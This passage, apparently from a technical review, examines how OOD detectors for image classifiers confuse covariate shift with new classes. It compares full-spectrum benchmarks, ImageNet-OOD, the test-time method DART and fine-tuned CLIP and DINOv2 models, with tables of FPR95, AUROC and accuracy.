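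With TIN-597 as the outliers, DUL had higher shifted accuracy and a lower FPR95 than every other outlier-trained method in the comparison. However, it could outperform all of them and still trade one ability against the other. A more direct test would vary DUL's weights, λ and γ, over a wide range and measure both abilities at each setting. If one setting gave both the best detection and the best shifted accuracy, that would be good evidence that the conflict was gone, at least for that network and those data. If the two best settings differed, the distance between them would show how much of the conflict remained.

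The methods are also harder to compare because they use different extra information. SCONE and AHA use the same kind of pool, but AHA also has human labels, so its better results show how much those labels help. These results don't establish whether a trade-off is unavoidable for a developer without labels.

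## Detectors that mistake new conditions for new classes

Some of the conflict remains even if nobody retrains the classifier. OOD scores change with appearance as well as with class, so a detector may reject an image of a car in snow that the classifier labels correctly. In the rejection test by Yang and colleagues, MSP rejected correctly labelled ImageNet images about three times as often when they were corrupted as when they were clean.

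### Counting shifted images as known

Researchers normally compute FPR95 and AUROC without shifted images. Full-spectrum evaluation adds these images to the known group that the detector should accept, although some researchers would have it reject some of them.

Suppose a detector gives 100 clean images of known classes scores above 60 and gives 100 novel images a score of 40 each. On the standard test it is perfect, with an FPR95 of 0% and an AUROC of 100%. Now add 100 noisy images of known classes, half scoring 50 and half scoring 20. To accept 95% of the 200 known images, the detector must accept 190, including at least 40 that score 20. The threshold therefore falls to 20, the detector accepts every novel image, and FPR95 rises to 100%. AUROC falls to 75%, because 50 of the 200 known images score below every novel image.

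If a share w of the known images are shifted, then

full-spectrum AUROC = (1 − w) × AUROC for clean against novel + w × AUROC for shifted against novel

FPR95 has no such formula. It depends on the lowest-scoring known images, many of which are likely to be shifted ones.

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* introduced this evaluation in 2022. One of its tests uses a small network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. The known group contains 10,000 more MNIST images, 9,298 digits from another handwritten collection and 26,032 house numbers. House numbers count as known here because they are digits, though they count as novel when the known classes are CIFAR-10's. The table gives FPR95 in per cent, with AUROC in brackets.

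| Score | Novel images | Standard test | Full-spectrum test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Letters | 43.09 (88.77) | 99.97 (32.54) |
| MSP | Clothing | 2.54 (99.44) | 99.90 (39.71) |
| MSP | CIFAR-10 photographs | 7.05 (98.68) | 98.01 (52.22) |
| SEM | Letters | 2.64 (99.50) | 10.93 (96.74) |
| SEM | Clothing | 40.09 (95.02) | 68.63 (80.20) |
| SEM | CIFAR-10 photographs | 54.43 (94.19) | 91.57 (69.29) |

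When clothing is the novel class, MSP goes from nearly perfect to useless. The formula implies that it ranks a shifted digit as more familiar than a piece of clothing only about 23% of the time.

SEM is the paper's own score. It estimates how typical an image's final features are, then subtracts an estimate of how typical its style is:

SEM(x) = log p(final features) − log p(style)

The style estimate uses only the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network's first layer, so an image that is unusual only in style should keep a high score. SEM does much better than MSP on the full-spectrum test. On the standard test, the known images don't change style, so style is useful evidence of a new class, and SEM is much worse than MSP at rejecting clothing and photographs.

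The style estimate alone had an FPR95 below 1% on every standard test with MNIST. A detector could therefore pass those tests without recognising new classes.

The same paper includes a test on chest X-rays, with X-rays from other hospitals as the covariate shift. MSP accepted 99.80% of CT scans, which count as novel, while SEM accepted only 2.24%. But SEM accepted 85.58% of CIFAR-10 photographs, which a detector for X-rays should easily reject.

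The MNIST result probably exaggerates the practical problem. A small network trained only on handwritten digits is likely to mislabel many house numbers, so rejecting them may be better than accepting them. ImageNet is a more realistic test.

### Full-spectrum results on ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues built the full-spectrum test in OpenOOD v1.5 by adding three kinds of shifted image to 45,000 clean ImageNet test images. The first is 10,000 corrupted images, drawn evenly from the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. The second is all of ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other renditions, and the third is ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs selected slightly differently from the originals. The novel images are the same as in the standard test, so results on the two tests are directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues report that the full-spectrum test is a significant challenge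 for every current method.

*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) gives more recent figures and introduces a method called RAS. RAS sorts an image's feature values and replaces the largest with the average largest value among known images, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on. Every image then has the same set of values, so its energy depends only on which features are strong and which are weak.

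The next table shows results averaged over five collections of novel images. The last column is calculated from the formula above, with about 50,000 shifted images among the 95,000 known ones. The calculation assumes the full-spectrum and standard results come from the same ResNet-50, which the paper does not specify. All figures are percentages.

| Score | Standard FPR95 | Full-spectrum FPR95 | Standard AUROC | Full-spectrum AUROC | Shifted against novel: AUROC |
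|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 57.14 | 72.23 | 81.55 | 67.71 | 55 |
| Energy | 50.46 | 68.82 | 84.03 | 66.67 | 51 |
| Nearest neighbour | 48.83 | 67.07 | 82.55 | 66.34 | 52 |
| ViM | 43.34 | 62.63 | 84.44 | 69.06 | 55 |
| RAS | 40.92 | 61.57 | 86.55 | 70.25 | 56 |
| ReAct | 42.46 | 61.97 | 87.15 | 73.64 | 61 |
| GradNorm | 60.31 | 69.62 | 83.34 | 75.17 | 68 |
| ASH | 35.05 | 56.54 | 89.68 | 76.25 | 64 |

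Every score does worse on the full-spectrum test, and several barely separate shifted known images from novel ones. The standard test also poorly predicts which score will do best there. Energy has a higher AUROC than MSP on the standard test but a lower one on the full-spectrum test. GradNorm, which uses the size of the gradients obtained by comparing the prediction with a uniform one, is unremarkable on the standard test but has the second-highest full-spectrum AUROC, although its FPR95 is still close to 70%.

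ASH, which removes most of an image's feature values and rescales the rest, scores highest on both tests. Its advantage comes from novel images that look very different from ImageNet photographs. On SSB-Hard, where the new classes resemble known ones, its full-spectrum AUROC is 54.66%, slightly below MSP's 56.66%.

The size of the drop depends partly on the mix of images. On ImageNet-200, with a smaller network, AUROC falls from 89.51% to 63.61% for RAS and from 87.51% to 58.96% for energy. That test keeps clean images from only 200 classes but includes all of ImageNet-R, so renditions dominate the known group. Full-spectrum figures from different benchmarks therefore aren't comparable.

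Training can reduce the problem somewhat. Zhang and colleagues found in OpenOOD v1.5 that data augmentation often improved detection on both the standard and full-spectrum tests. AugMix, for instance, raised ASH's standard AUROC on the near group from 78.17% to 82.16%.

### New classes without a new style

The standard test has the opposite weakness, because a detector can often do well on it by responding to the source or style of the novel images rather than to their classes. Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to remove these cues.

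They took its images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that also supplied the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the known and novel images were collected in the same way. They removed the 1,000 known classes along with every broader or narrower category, since a picture labelled "frozen dessert" may show ice cream, a known class. They also removed all living things, whose categories overlap in ways that the label hierarchy misses. Finally, they spent 20 hours choosing 637 classes by hand, leaving out confusing ones such as the viola, which looks almost the same as a violin. They spent another 6 hours removing images with wrong labels.

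Most of the gains from newer scores disappear on these images. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over 13 convolutional networks. OpenImage-O is an ordinary collection of novel images from a different source.

| Score | Clean against OpenImage-O | Clean against ImageNet-OOD | Corrupted against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 55.5 | 48.0 |
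| Largest logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 52.3 | 40.4 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 51.5 | 38.9 |
| Largest cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 55.4 | 36.3 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 46.4 | 35.9 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 51.5 | 46.2 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 41.4 | 35.0 |

ASH-B, a version of ASH, beats MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but is 0.3 points worse on ImageNet-OOD. The best score on ImageNet-OOD, which uses the cosine between an image's features and the weights of each class, is only 0.9 points ahead of MSP. When shifted images are the known group, no score beats MSP. Every score ranks the renditions in ImageNet-R as less familiar, on average, than images of new classes.

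ReAct's poor results may come partly from its settings. Yang and colleagues used those its inventors recommended for ImageNet, and how well ReAct works depends strongly on how a network was trained.

A driving system photographs a deer with the same camera and in the same weather as it photographs cars. In this respect, ImageNet-OOD is closer to deployment than a collection of textures or house numbers, although a new class can also appear in new conditions.

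### Equal distance and a zoomed ostrich

Images in ImageNet-R might be easier to detect simply because they differ more from the training images. To check this, Yang and colleagues measured each image's distance to its nearest ImageNet image, using features from a separate network trained without labels on other photographs. They split ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by this distance and calculated each group's AUROC against clean ImageNet images.

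At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct detected the renditions of known classes better than new classes, and the difference was statistically significant for all three. Part of the reason may be that the classifier mislabels many renditions, in which case a low score could be a useful warning. But energy also rejected most of the correctly labelled renditions in the same researchers' rejection test, so mislabelling can't be the whole explanation.

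A slight zoom can be enough to make a detector reject a familiar class, as one photograph of an ostrich shows. MSP and the three newer scores all ranked the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of the novel images in ImageNet-OOD. After the zoom, the classifier still predicted "ostrich" with 98% confidence, and MSP ranked the photograph above 95.3% of the novel images. Energy ranked it above only 83.7%, ViM above 61.6% and ReAct above 61.4%. ViM and ReAct would therefore reject the ostrich at a threshold that rejects 75% of the novel images. One photograph can't show how often a zoom has this effect, but the classifier's confidence hardly changed, so the lower rankings do not reflect a failure to recognise the bird.

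Some of this sensitivity exists before training. Yang and colleagues also applied the scores to five networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so no image should score as more familiar than another, and AUROC should be near 50%. It was near 50% for new classes, but blurred images consistently scored as less familiar than clean ones, and noisy images as more familiar. So a network's structure alone can make its scores respond to blur and noise.

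Real changes in lighting and camera settings also affect the scores. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a screen and took about 202,000 new photographs of them, varying the room lighting and the camera's sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. MSP, ODIN and ViM clearly separated the original photographs from textures, but the scores of the new photographs spread across the whole range between the two, so no threshold would treat them all alike. Some new photographs were so dark or bright that they had lost the object's essential features, and rejecting those would be reasonable.

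### Varying class and appearance separately

ImageNet-OOD changes the class while keeping appearance roughly constant. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) vary both class and appearance gradually. They argue that there is no exact point at which an image becomes out-of-distribution, just as there is no exact point at which a heap of sand stops being a heap as grains are removed (the sorites paradox, which their subtitle refers to). A benchmark should therefore, in their view, measure how far each image has shifted.

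They measure this with CLIP, a model trained to give an image and its caption similar features. They wrote short texts that combine different objects with different styles, and used them to learn a rotation of CLIP's text features that puts object information in one half and style information in the other. The same rotation also splits image features this way. An image's semantic shift is its distance from nearby ImageNet images in the object half, and its covariate shift is that distance in the style half.

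Long and colleagues sorted 11.6 million images from ImageNet-21K into eight levels of each shift. They also generated synthetic images in 51 styles, such as papercut and stained glass. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in points, for each extra level of shift.

| Score | Real images: class | Real images: appearance | Synthetic images: class | Synthetic images: appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
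| MSP | +5.59 | −1.95 | +2.33 | +0.23 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.50 | −1.98 | +2.71 | +2.91 |
| Nearest neighbour | +6.64 | −2.18 | +3.30 | +1.71 |
| ASH | +5.56 | −1.73 | +3.52 | +0.75 |
| GradNorm | +1.27 | −0.56 | +2.85 | −0.72 |
| RankFeat | +0.79 | +0.83 | +0.91 | −1.03 |

For most scores, the difference in class has the largest effect. MSP's AUROC on real images rises by about 39 points from the lowest level of semantic shift to the highest. GradNorm and RankFeat are exceptions, gaining only about 9 and 6 points. Long and colleagues suggest that these two scores rely on low-level features that CLIP does not capture.

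That explanation only partly fits GradNorm, which responds to class about as much as the other scores do on synthetic images. RankFeat, which removes the strongest component of the network's features, may work badly on this kind of network. In OpenOOD v1.5, its AUROC on ImageNet was 50.99% for near classes and 53.93% for far ones, barely above chance.

Among real images, a more unusual appearance makes novel images slightly harder to detect, perhaps because it obscures the object. But among synthetic images, which include much more extreme styles, it makes them easier to detect with four of the six scores in the table. For the Mahalanobis score, the change per level is larger for appearance than for class, although the levels of the two shifts aren't necessarily the same size.

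These results are compatible with those from ImageNet-OOD. The photographs in ImageNet-21K vary little in style, whereas the style changes in ImageNet-R are drastic, so a detector is more likely to mistake them for new classes. The two studies also measure different things. Long and colleagues treat every test image as one the detector should reject, so they don't measure how often it wrongly rejects shifted images of known classes.

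Semantic and covariate shift also tend to occur together in their real images from ImageNet-21K, so no image combines the smallest semantic shift with the largest covariate shift. The synthetic set has 5,000 images for every combination, so it separates the two shifts better, but generated images may contain traces that a detector can recognise.

### When known and novel images change together

Full-spectrum tests shift only the images of known classes, but conditions such as snow affect images of unknown classes too. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the same corruption to both groups, using 15 corruption types at the highest severity.

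The corruption no longer distinguishes the groups, but it still makes them harder to separate. With a Swin-T vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, MSP's average FPR95 rises from 60.16% on clean images to 85.42% on corrupted ones, and its AUROC falls from 84.31% to 63.39%. The threshold for FPR95 is set on the corrupted known images, so a threshold chosen on clean images can't be the cause.

Scores based on training statistics can do even worse. With a large convolutional network, ViM's AUROC falls from 87.60% on clean ImageNet images to 30.28% on corrupted ones, and that of the single-layer Mahalanobis score falls from 80.57% to 26.25%. On the corrupted images, both methods usually rank novel images as more in-distribution than known ones.

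Lee and colleagues nevertheless found a direction in feature space that still separated the two groups. It runs from the average features of the novel images to the average features of the known ones. The direction changes with the corruption, and finding it this way requires knowing which images are novel. Their method, DART, estimates it from unlabelled test images as they arrive in batches:

1. In the first batch, DART calculates MSP for every image and splits the scores at the point that best divides them into two groups. It averages the features of each group to obtain a "known" prototype and a "novel" one.
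2. For each image in a later batch, it measures the distance d_known to the known prototype and the distance d_novel to the novel one. The score is d_novel / (d_known + d_novel). An image at a distance of 2 from the known prototype and 6 from the novel one scores 0.75, which suggests a known class.
3. It splits these scores into two groups again, discards images unusually far from their prototype, and averages the features of the rest.
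4. It moves each prototype part of the way towards the new average, so that the prototypes follow gradual changes without jumping at every batch.

DART keeps separate prototypes for several layers and averages their scores, because corruptions affect layers differently. In one example, known and novel images became harder to separate in the later layers under Gaussian noise and in the earlier layers under defocus blur.

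If the first grouping is poor, the prototypes can become reversed and stay that way. DART periodically compares them with a fresh MSP-based estimate and swaps them if they appear to be. Without this check, performance collapsed under shot noise in one test.

The classifier's weights never change, so its accuracy stays the same. The table gives FPR95 in per cent, with AUROC in brackets. OODD also adapts during testing, but it uses stored training data to represent the known classes.

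| Known classes and network | Method | Corrupted images | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Swin-T | MSP | 85.42 (63.39) | 60.16 (84.31) |
| CIFAR-100, Swin-T | DART | 38.90 (81.28) | 31.86 (88.03) |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | MSP | 89.19 (61.62) | 80.37 (75.29) |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | OODD | 54.43 (83.56) | 33.19 (91.93) |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | DART | 52.73 (77.69) | 33.12 (89.78) |
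| ImageNet, RegNetY | MSP | 71.57 (72.81) | 44.64 (86.94) |
| ImageNet, RegNetY | ODIN | 59.31 (80.01) | 60.84 (81.86) |
| ImageNet, RegNetY | DART | 19.16 (89.05) | 15.95 (96.13) |

DART has a much lower FPR95 than MSP in all three settings. On CIFAR-100, DART and OODD have similar FPR95 and OODD has the higher AUROC, so DART's main advantages over OODD there are that it needs no training data and much less computation.

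The comparison with MSP isn't entirely fair, because MSP judges each image alone, while DART learns from a stream of images, half of which are novel in the main tests. Real streams usually contain far fewer novel images. Lee and colleagues report that DART still works when only 1% of images are novel, if a special starting procedure has first found a stable direction.

The two prototypes might also separate images by weather rather than by whether their class is known or novel. One experiment is evidence against this, because DART had an AUROC of 93.93% when each batch mixed clean and noisy images, compared with 67.43% for MSP. But the known and novel images each included both conditions. A harder case would be a stream in which most known images are clear, a few are snowy and novel classes are rare.

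DART also relies on novel images having something in common. Its AUROC stayed above 91% when two collections of novel images were mixed, but fell to 68.08% when all five were. Lee and colleagues consider such a mixture unlikely in practice, since a car's camera won't record medical scans.

The gain is smallest on ImageNet-O, whose novel images come from ImageNet-21K and so resemble the known ones in source and style. They were also selected because they fool classifiers. Under corruption, DART's AUROC on ImageNet-O is 66.63%, compared with 62.18% for MSP, and DART accepts 68.87% of the novel images, compared with only 2.55% on textures. Much of DART's average improvement may therefore depend on novel images that differ from the known ones in more than class.

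## Large pretrained and vision-language models

CLIP was trained on images and captions from the web, and DINOv2 on a very large collection of images without captions. Their training images were far more varied than those used for the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks in most trade-off experiments. Developers often adapt such a model to their own classes, and the trade-off can return when they do. When one adapted version of CLIP received 32 training images per class instead of one, its accuracy on shifted images rose from 61.9% to 62.8%, but its OOD detection worsened, with FPR95 rising from 79.6% to 85.9%. Other ways of adapting CLIP improved both accuracy on shifted images and OOD detection. Few studies measure both on the same adapted model, and their results depend heavily on the OOD score used.

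### Classifying by comparing images with text

CLIP gives an image and its caption similar features, using one encoder for images and another for text. To build a classifier, a developer writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a truck". The model then computes the cosine similarity sₖ(x) between the features of image x and those of the text for class k, and predicts the class with the highest similarity. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training images for the task.

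Dividing the similarities by a temperature τ turns them into logits. The maximum concept matching (MCM) score is the largest softmax probability:

MCM(x) = maxₖ exp(sₖ(x)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ(x)/τ)

At CLIP's default temperature of about 0.01, this is MSP. *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (Ming and Li, 2023) recommends tuning the temperature instead. A made-up example with three classes, two of them similar car models, shows why the temperature matters.

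| Image | Similarities | Score at τ = 0.01 | Score at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known car | 0.30, 0.29, 0.20 | 73% | 34.5% |
| Landscape (novel) | 0.20, 0.17, 0.16 | 94% | 34.1% |

At the low temperature, the score depends mostly on the gap between the top two classes, so the car looks less familiar than the landscape because it resembles another car model. At the high temperature, the score depends on how far the top similarity is above the average, and the car correctly looks more familiar. Ming and Li saw a similar problem when they fine-tuned CLIP on car models and tested it on scenes. The MSP scores of the cars and scenes overlapped heavily, but the largest similarity alone separated them well.

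### How fine-tuning can do harm

*Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2023) reports that fine-tuning all of CLIP's weights on ImageNet raised its ImageNet accuracy from 68.33% to 81.53%, but lowered its average accuracy on five shifted datasets from 58.39% to 57.50%. Accuracy changed much more on some of the individual datasets. It rose by almost 10 points on ImageNet-V2, whose photographs resemble the originals, but fell from 77.71% to 70.14% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other renditions. With a larger CLIP model, average accuracy on the shifted datasets fell by 5 points.

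The labelled images are mostly photographs, so the training loss favours features that help with photographs and does nothing to preserve those useful for drawings. In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) tested models on images in which shape and texture suggest different classes. Fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered the share of correct answers that followed the shape from 47.3% to 34.5%. A sketch keeps an object's shape but loses its texture, so greater reliance on texture should make sketches harder to recognise.

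Fine-tuning can also make detection worse, because training on labels for the known classes does not encourage the network to keep features that are useful only for new classes. Tu and colleagues compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 44 fine-tuned on ImageNet, and some of the fine-tuned models were worse at detection despite higher accuracy. Models first trained on about 12,000 ImageNet classes detected new classes better than those trained only on the usual 1,000, although their accuracy was not much higher. This fits the idea that training with a wider range of labels preserves more useful features. However, Tu and colleagues scored the zero-shot models with MCM and the fine-tuned ones with MSP, so the choice of score may explain part of the difference between those two groups.

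### Protecting accuracy under shift

Several methods adapt CLIP while limiting the drop in accuracy on shifted data that fine-tuning can cause. WiSE-FT, from *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models. FLYP, from *Finetune like you pretrain* (2022), keeps CLIP's original image-and-text loss during fine-tuning. Both improve accuracy on shifted data over ordinary fine-tuning without reducing ID accuracy, but these results do not measure how well the models detect new classes.

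Oh and colleagues designed their method, CaRot, to also keep the model's confidence in line with its accuracy. It uses the image-and-text loss, encourages more varied image features, and trains the network to match the predictions of a copy whose weights are a slowly updated average of its own. CaRot reached 83.13% accuracy on ImageNet and 62.55% on the shifted collections. Its calibration error on shifted images was 0.079, against 0.219 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.074 for zero-shot CLIP.

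The theorem behind CaRot does not explain these gains. It bounds the error on shifted data by a sum that includes d/σ, where d is the number of features and σ is the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix after scaling each feature to unit variance. These singular values average 1, so σ is at most 1 and the term is at least d. But the error cannot exceed 1, so the bound holds for every network. In the experiments, matching the averaged network raised accuracy on shifted data from 59.40% to 62.28%, and encouraging varied features added only 0.27 points.

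Oh and colleagues measured calibration only on known classes, so their results don't show whether better calibration helps detection. It might, since an overconfident network is more likely to give a novel image a high MSP. But a network that is well calibrated on paintings of dogs can still classify a deer as a horse with high confidence.

### CRoFT and the joint test

In *CRoFT*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured both abilities on the same models. They randomly chose 40% of ImageNet's classes as known and treated the rest as novel. The shifted images came from four variants of ImageNet, including sketches and renditions. CRoFT leaves CLIP's encoders unchanged and trains one linear layer, called an adapter, after each encoder.

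Its training loss has two added terms. The first penalises the squared gradient of the energy with respect to the adapter weights, which is meant to bring the energy of known images to a minimum. A zero gradient can also mark a maximum, so the penalty alone does not guarantee low energy. The second trains the classifier on altered image features, generated to differ as much as possible from the originals while remaining recognisable.

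The table shows results, in percentages, with 32 training images per class and energy as the score. CoOp learns the words around the class name instead of using a fixed phrase like "a photo of a", while Tip-Adapter-F also compares each image with stored training images.

| Method | ID accuracy | Shifted accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 78.2 | 58.4 | 75.6 | 77.3 |
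| CoOp | 83.0 | 61.5 | 79.1 | 70.6 |
| Tip-Adapter-F | 83.3 | 62.8 | 68.1 | 85.9 |
| CRoFT | 83.1 | 63.1 | 86.5 | 55.2 |

As Tip-Adapter-F's training set grew from one to 32 images per class, its accuracy rose on both clean and shifted images, but its detection AUROC fell from 76.3% to 68.1%. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also reports that more training images do not consistently improve detection, and suggests overconfidence as the reason. But adapting CLIP does not always involve a trade-off, since CoOp did better than zero-shot CLIP on all four measures.

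CRoFT's advantage is almost entirely in detection. Its accuracy on shifted data is only 0.3 points above Tip-Adapter-F's, which is less than CRoFT's standard error of 0.5. Zhu and colleagues argue that the energy penalty also improves generalisation, but removing it lowered accuracy on shifted data by only 0.3 points in the ImageNet experiments. On VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, removing it lowered accuracy more, from 80.21% to 77.56%.

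Their theorem gives little additional support. It bounds how much the loss on shifted data can exceed the training loss, but the bound includes that same gap, measured at the solution training is meant to find. It also assumes the energy has little curvature there, which the penalty does not ensure.

### A different score, a different verdict

Energy is a weak score for zero-shot CLIP, which makes CRoFT's improvement look larger. *ΔEnergy* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, used the same kind of ImageNet split. For clean known images, zero-shot CLIP had an FPR95 of 76.72% with energy and 53.34% with MCM, so switching from energy to MCM helped about as much as CRoFT's training did in the earlier paper.

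The later paper also tests CRoFT with MCM. In the next table, the known classes come from VLCS and PACS, which has four visual styles. Each model is tested on a PACS style or VLCS collection left out of its training, and the novel images show textures, food and other objects. FPR95 measures how well the detector separates the novel images from the shifted known ones. All figures are percentages.

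| Method, with MCM | PACS: shifted accuracy | VLCS: shifted accuracy | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 96.1 | 75.1 | 27.2 |
| CoOp | 96.3 | 78.3 | 24.0 |
| CRoFT | 97.3 | 80.2 | 56.5 |
| EBM | 97.2 | 81.7 | 22.2 |

With MCM, CRoFT has more than double the FPR95 of zero-shot CLIP. In the earlier paper, which used the same collections but the better of energy and nearest-neighbour distance as the score, CRoFT had an average FPR95 of 40.0%, against 52.2% for zero-shot CLIP with nearest-neighbour distance. CRoFT therefore improves both generalisation and detection with the earlier paper's scores, but with MCM it improves generalisation and worsens detection.

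EBM, the new paper's training method, learns the prompt as CoOp does and adds a loss based on how the energy changes when some of the image's features are removed. It improved both accuracy on shifted data and detection over zero-shot CLIP when both used the same detection score. This is the best evidence here that adapting CLIP need not create a conflict between generalisation and detection.

The result is less impressive on the ImageNet split. Of the ten adapted models, EBM had the highest shifted accuracy, 63.28%, and the lowest FPR95, 65.90%. But that FPR95 uses the paper's new score, ΔEnergy, which gave 67.16% without fine-tuning, and the difference is smaller than the variation between EBM's runs. GalLoP, which learns several prompts, had the highest ID accuracy, 84.51%, and the worst FPR95, 91.17%, though its FPR95 uses a different score.

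ΔEnergy sets the top similarity to zero, recalculates the energy and measures the increase. In the experiments, Zhu and colleagues do this separately for the top two similarities and average the results. With only the top similarity, the increase is almost exactly −log(1 − MSP), which ranks images in the same order as MSP. The two methods therefore perform similarly, with AUROCs of 78.68% for ΔEnergy and 78.64% for MSP when the known images are shifted.

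Zhu and colleagues state a theorem that a known image has a higher ΔEnergy than a novel one whenever its top similarity is higher. The earlier example contradicts this. The car has a higher top similarity than the landscape, but with the paper's settings its ΔEnergy is 0.81, against 1.40 for the landscape. The theorem would need a further condition on the other similarities.

Even with pretraining, detectors also mistake known classes under new conditions for new classes. On the ImageNet split, zero-shot CLIP's FPR95 with MCM rose from 53.34% to 70.30% when shifted images of the known classes replaced the clean ones. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) likewise reports a significant drop in performance under covariate shift for every CLIP-based method it tests.

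### DINOv2 and a mixture of experts

DINOv2 has no text encoder, so a developer needs labelled images to build a classifier from its features. The features can still be used to compute a nearest-neighbour score for detection without fine-tuning. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average FPR95 of 29.27% for this score, with ImageNet as the known data and four collections of novel images. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet made detection worse on three of the four collections.

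Their alternative divides the ImageNet classes into groups of related classes and gives each group its own copy of the network's last block, called an expert. A small router sends each image to one expert, which learns to distinguish the classes in its group and to recognise images from outside the group. Training also uses a version of Mixup that blends images less strongly for classes the network already recognises well. Mixup made the features grow in length, which harmed detection, so Zhao and colleagues added a penalty against this growth. The new Mixup alone gave an FPR95 of 30.43%, slightly worse than no fine-tuning, and adding the penalty lowered it to 23.85%.

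| Pretrained model | Method | ID accuracy (%) | Average FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | MSP | 79.39 | 59.89 |
| CLIP | MCM | 67.01 | 42.74 |
| CLIP | Mixture of experts | 68.56 | 20.02 |
| DINOv2 | MSP | 86.01 | 48.13 |
| DINOv2 | Nearest neighbour | 86.01 | 28.34 |
| DINOv2 | Mixture of experts | 86.40 | 17.01 |

With DINOv2, the experts improved detection greatly and ID accuracy slightly. But Zhao and colleagues did not measure accuracy on shifted images, so we can't tell from these results whether the trade-off remains. Experts trained on groups of ImageNet photographs might still be less accurate on drawings than the original features, as happened when Oh and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP.

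### What "novel" means after pretraining on the web

Ming and Li define novelty by the classes of the current task rather than those seen in pretraining. A CIFAR-10 network trained from scratch has never seen a labelled house number, but CLIP has almost certainly seen deer with captions that name them. If a developer gives CLIP only the labels "car", "truck" and "bus", a deer is still novel under this definition because none of the labels is right. Adding "deer" to the list makes the same image known without changing the network's weights.

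When CLIP detects out-of-distribution objects well, it may therefore be recognising familiar objects that are missing from the list. This is weaker evidence of how CLIP would respond to something absent from its pretraining data, which outside researchers often cannot inspect.

Covariate shift raises the same difficulty, since the web also contains sketches and paintings. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers retrained CLIP on natural images only, and its accuracy on shifted data dropped to about the level of networks trained on ImageNet alone. Much of CLIP's robustness may therefore come from training data that already included the shifted conditions.

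Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, argue that unusual inputs to models trained on the web should not be defined by categories missing from the training data. Their benchmark instead uses images of common categories in which the object is either peripheral to the scene or unusual in form. The ten vision-language models they tested were notably less accurate on its roughly 40,000 yes-or-no questions than on questions about ordinary images. Some of this drop may come from selecting images that CLIP-like models matched poorly with the correct label. *OODBench* measures whether a model answers correctly about unusual inputs, not whether it can reject an input that fits none of its labels, so it provides no evidence about the detection half of the trade-off.

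## Scoring classification and rejection together

A deployed system either labels each image or rejects it. A single score can cover both outcomes, but only after someone decides which outcome is right for each kind of image. A deer should be rejected, because no label on the list fits it. Researchers disagree about whether to label or reject shifted images of known classes, such as the car in snow, and their choice can change which of two methods scores higher.

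### Accepting or rejecting every shifted image

Researchers studying the trade-off usually require the detector to accept every image of a known class. The car in snow, for example, has a correct label, and a good enough classifier would predict it. Li and colleagues add that designers deliberately make predictions insensitive to harmless changes, through data augmentation and through convolutional layers, which respond to an object in much the same way wherever it appears. They argue that using those predictions to flag harmless changes works against the design.

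Other researchers ask the detector to reject every shifted image. Averly and Chao point out in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* that accepting every shifted image assumes the classifier labels them all correctly, while rejecting every one assumes it labels none of them correctly.

They checked these assumptions with a standard ResNet-50 and a zero-shot CLIP model of similar design. They used MSP as the detector and set its threshold to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet images. ImageNet-V2 contains newer photographs, and ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because classifiers had confidently mislabelled them. All figures are percentages.

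| Shifted images | ResNet-50: correct | ResNet-50: accepted | CLIP: correct | CLIP: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 72.4 | 93.9 | 59.5 | 95.4 |
| Sketches | 24.1 | 65.7 | 35.5 | 78.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2 | 71.6 | 60.6 | 92.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.0 | 81.5 | 22.8 | 89.5 |

Neither assumption holds for most of these collections. The ResNet-50 mislabels about three in four sketches, so accepting every sketch would pass those errors on to users. CLIP correctly labels three in five of the renditions in ImageNet-R, and rejecting all of them would discard those correct labels.

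The table also gives a minimum for the share of images that MSP accepted with a wrong label. On ImageNet-R, MSP accepted 71.6% of the images although the ResNet-50 labelled only 36.2% correctly, so at least 35.4% were accepted with a wrong label. CLIP was 24 points more accurate, but the minimum fell only to 31.7% because MSP accepted many more images. On ImageNet-A, every image that MSP accepted with the ResNet-50 had a wrong label.

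### Ink on photographs of skin

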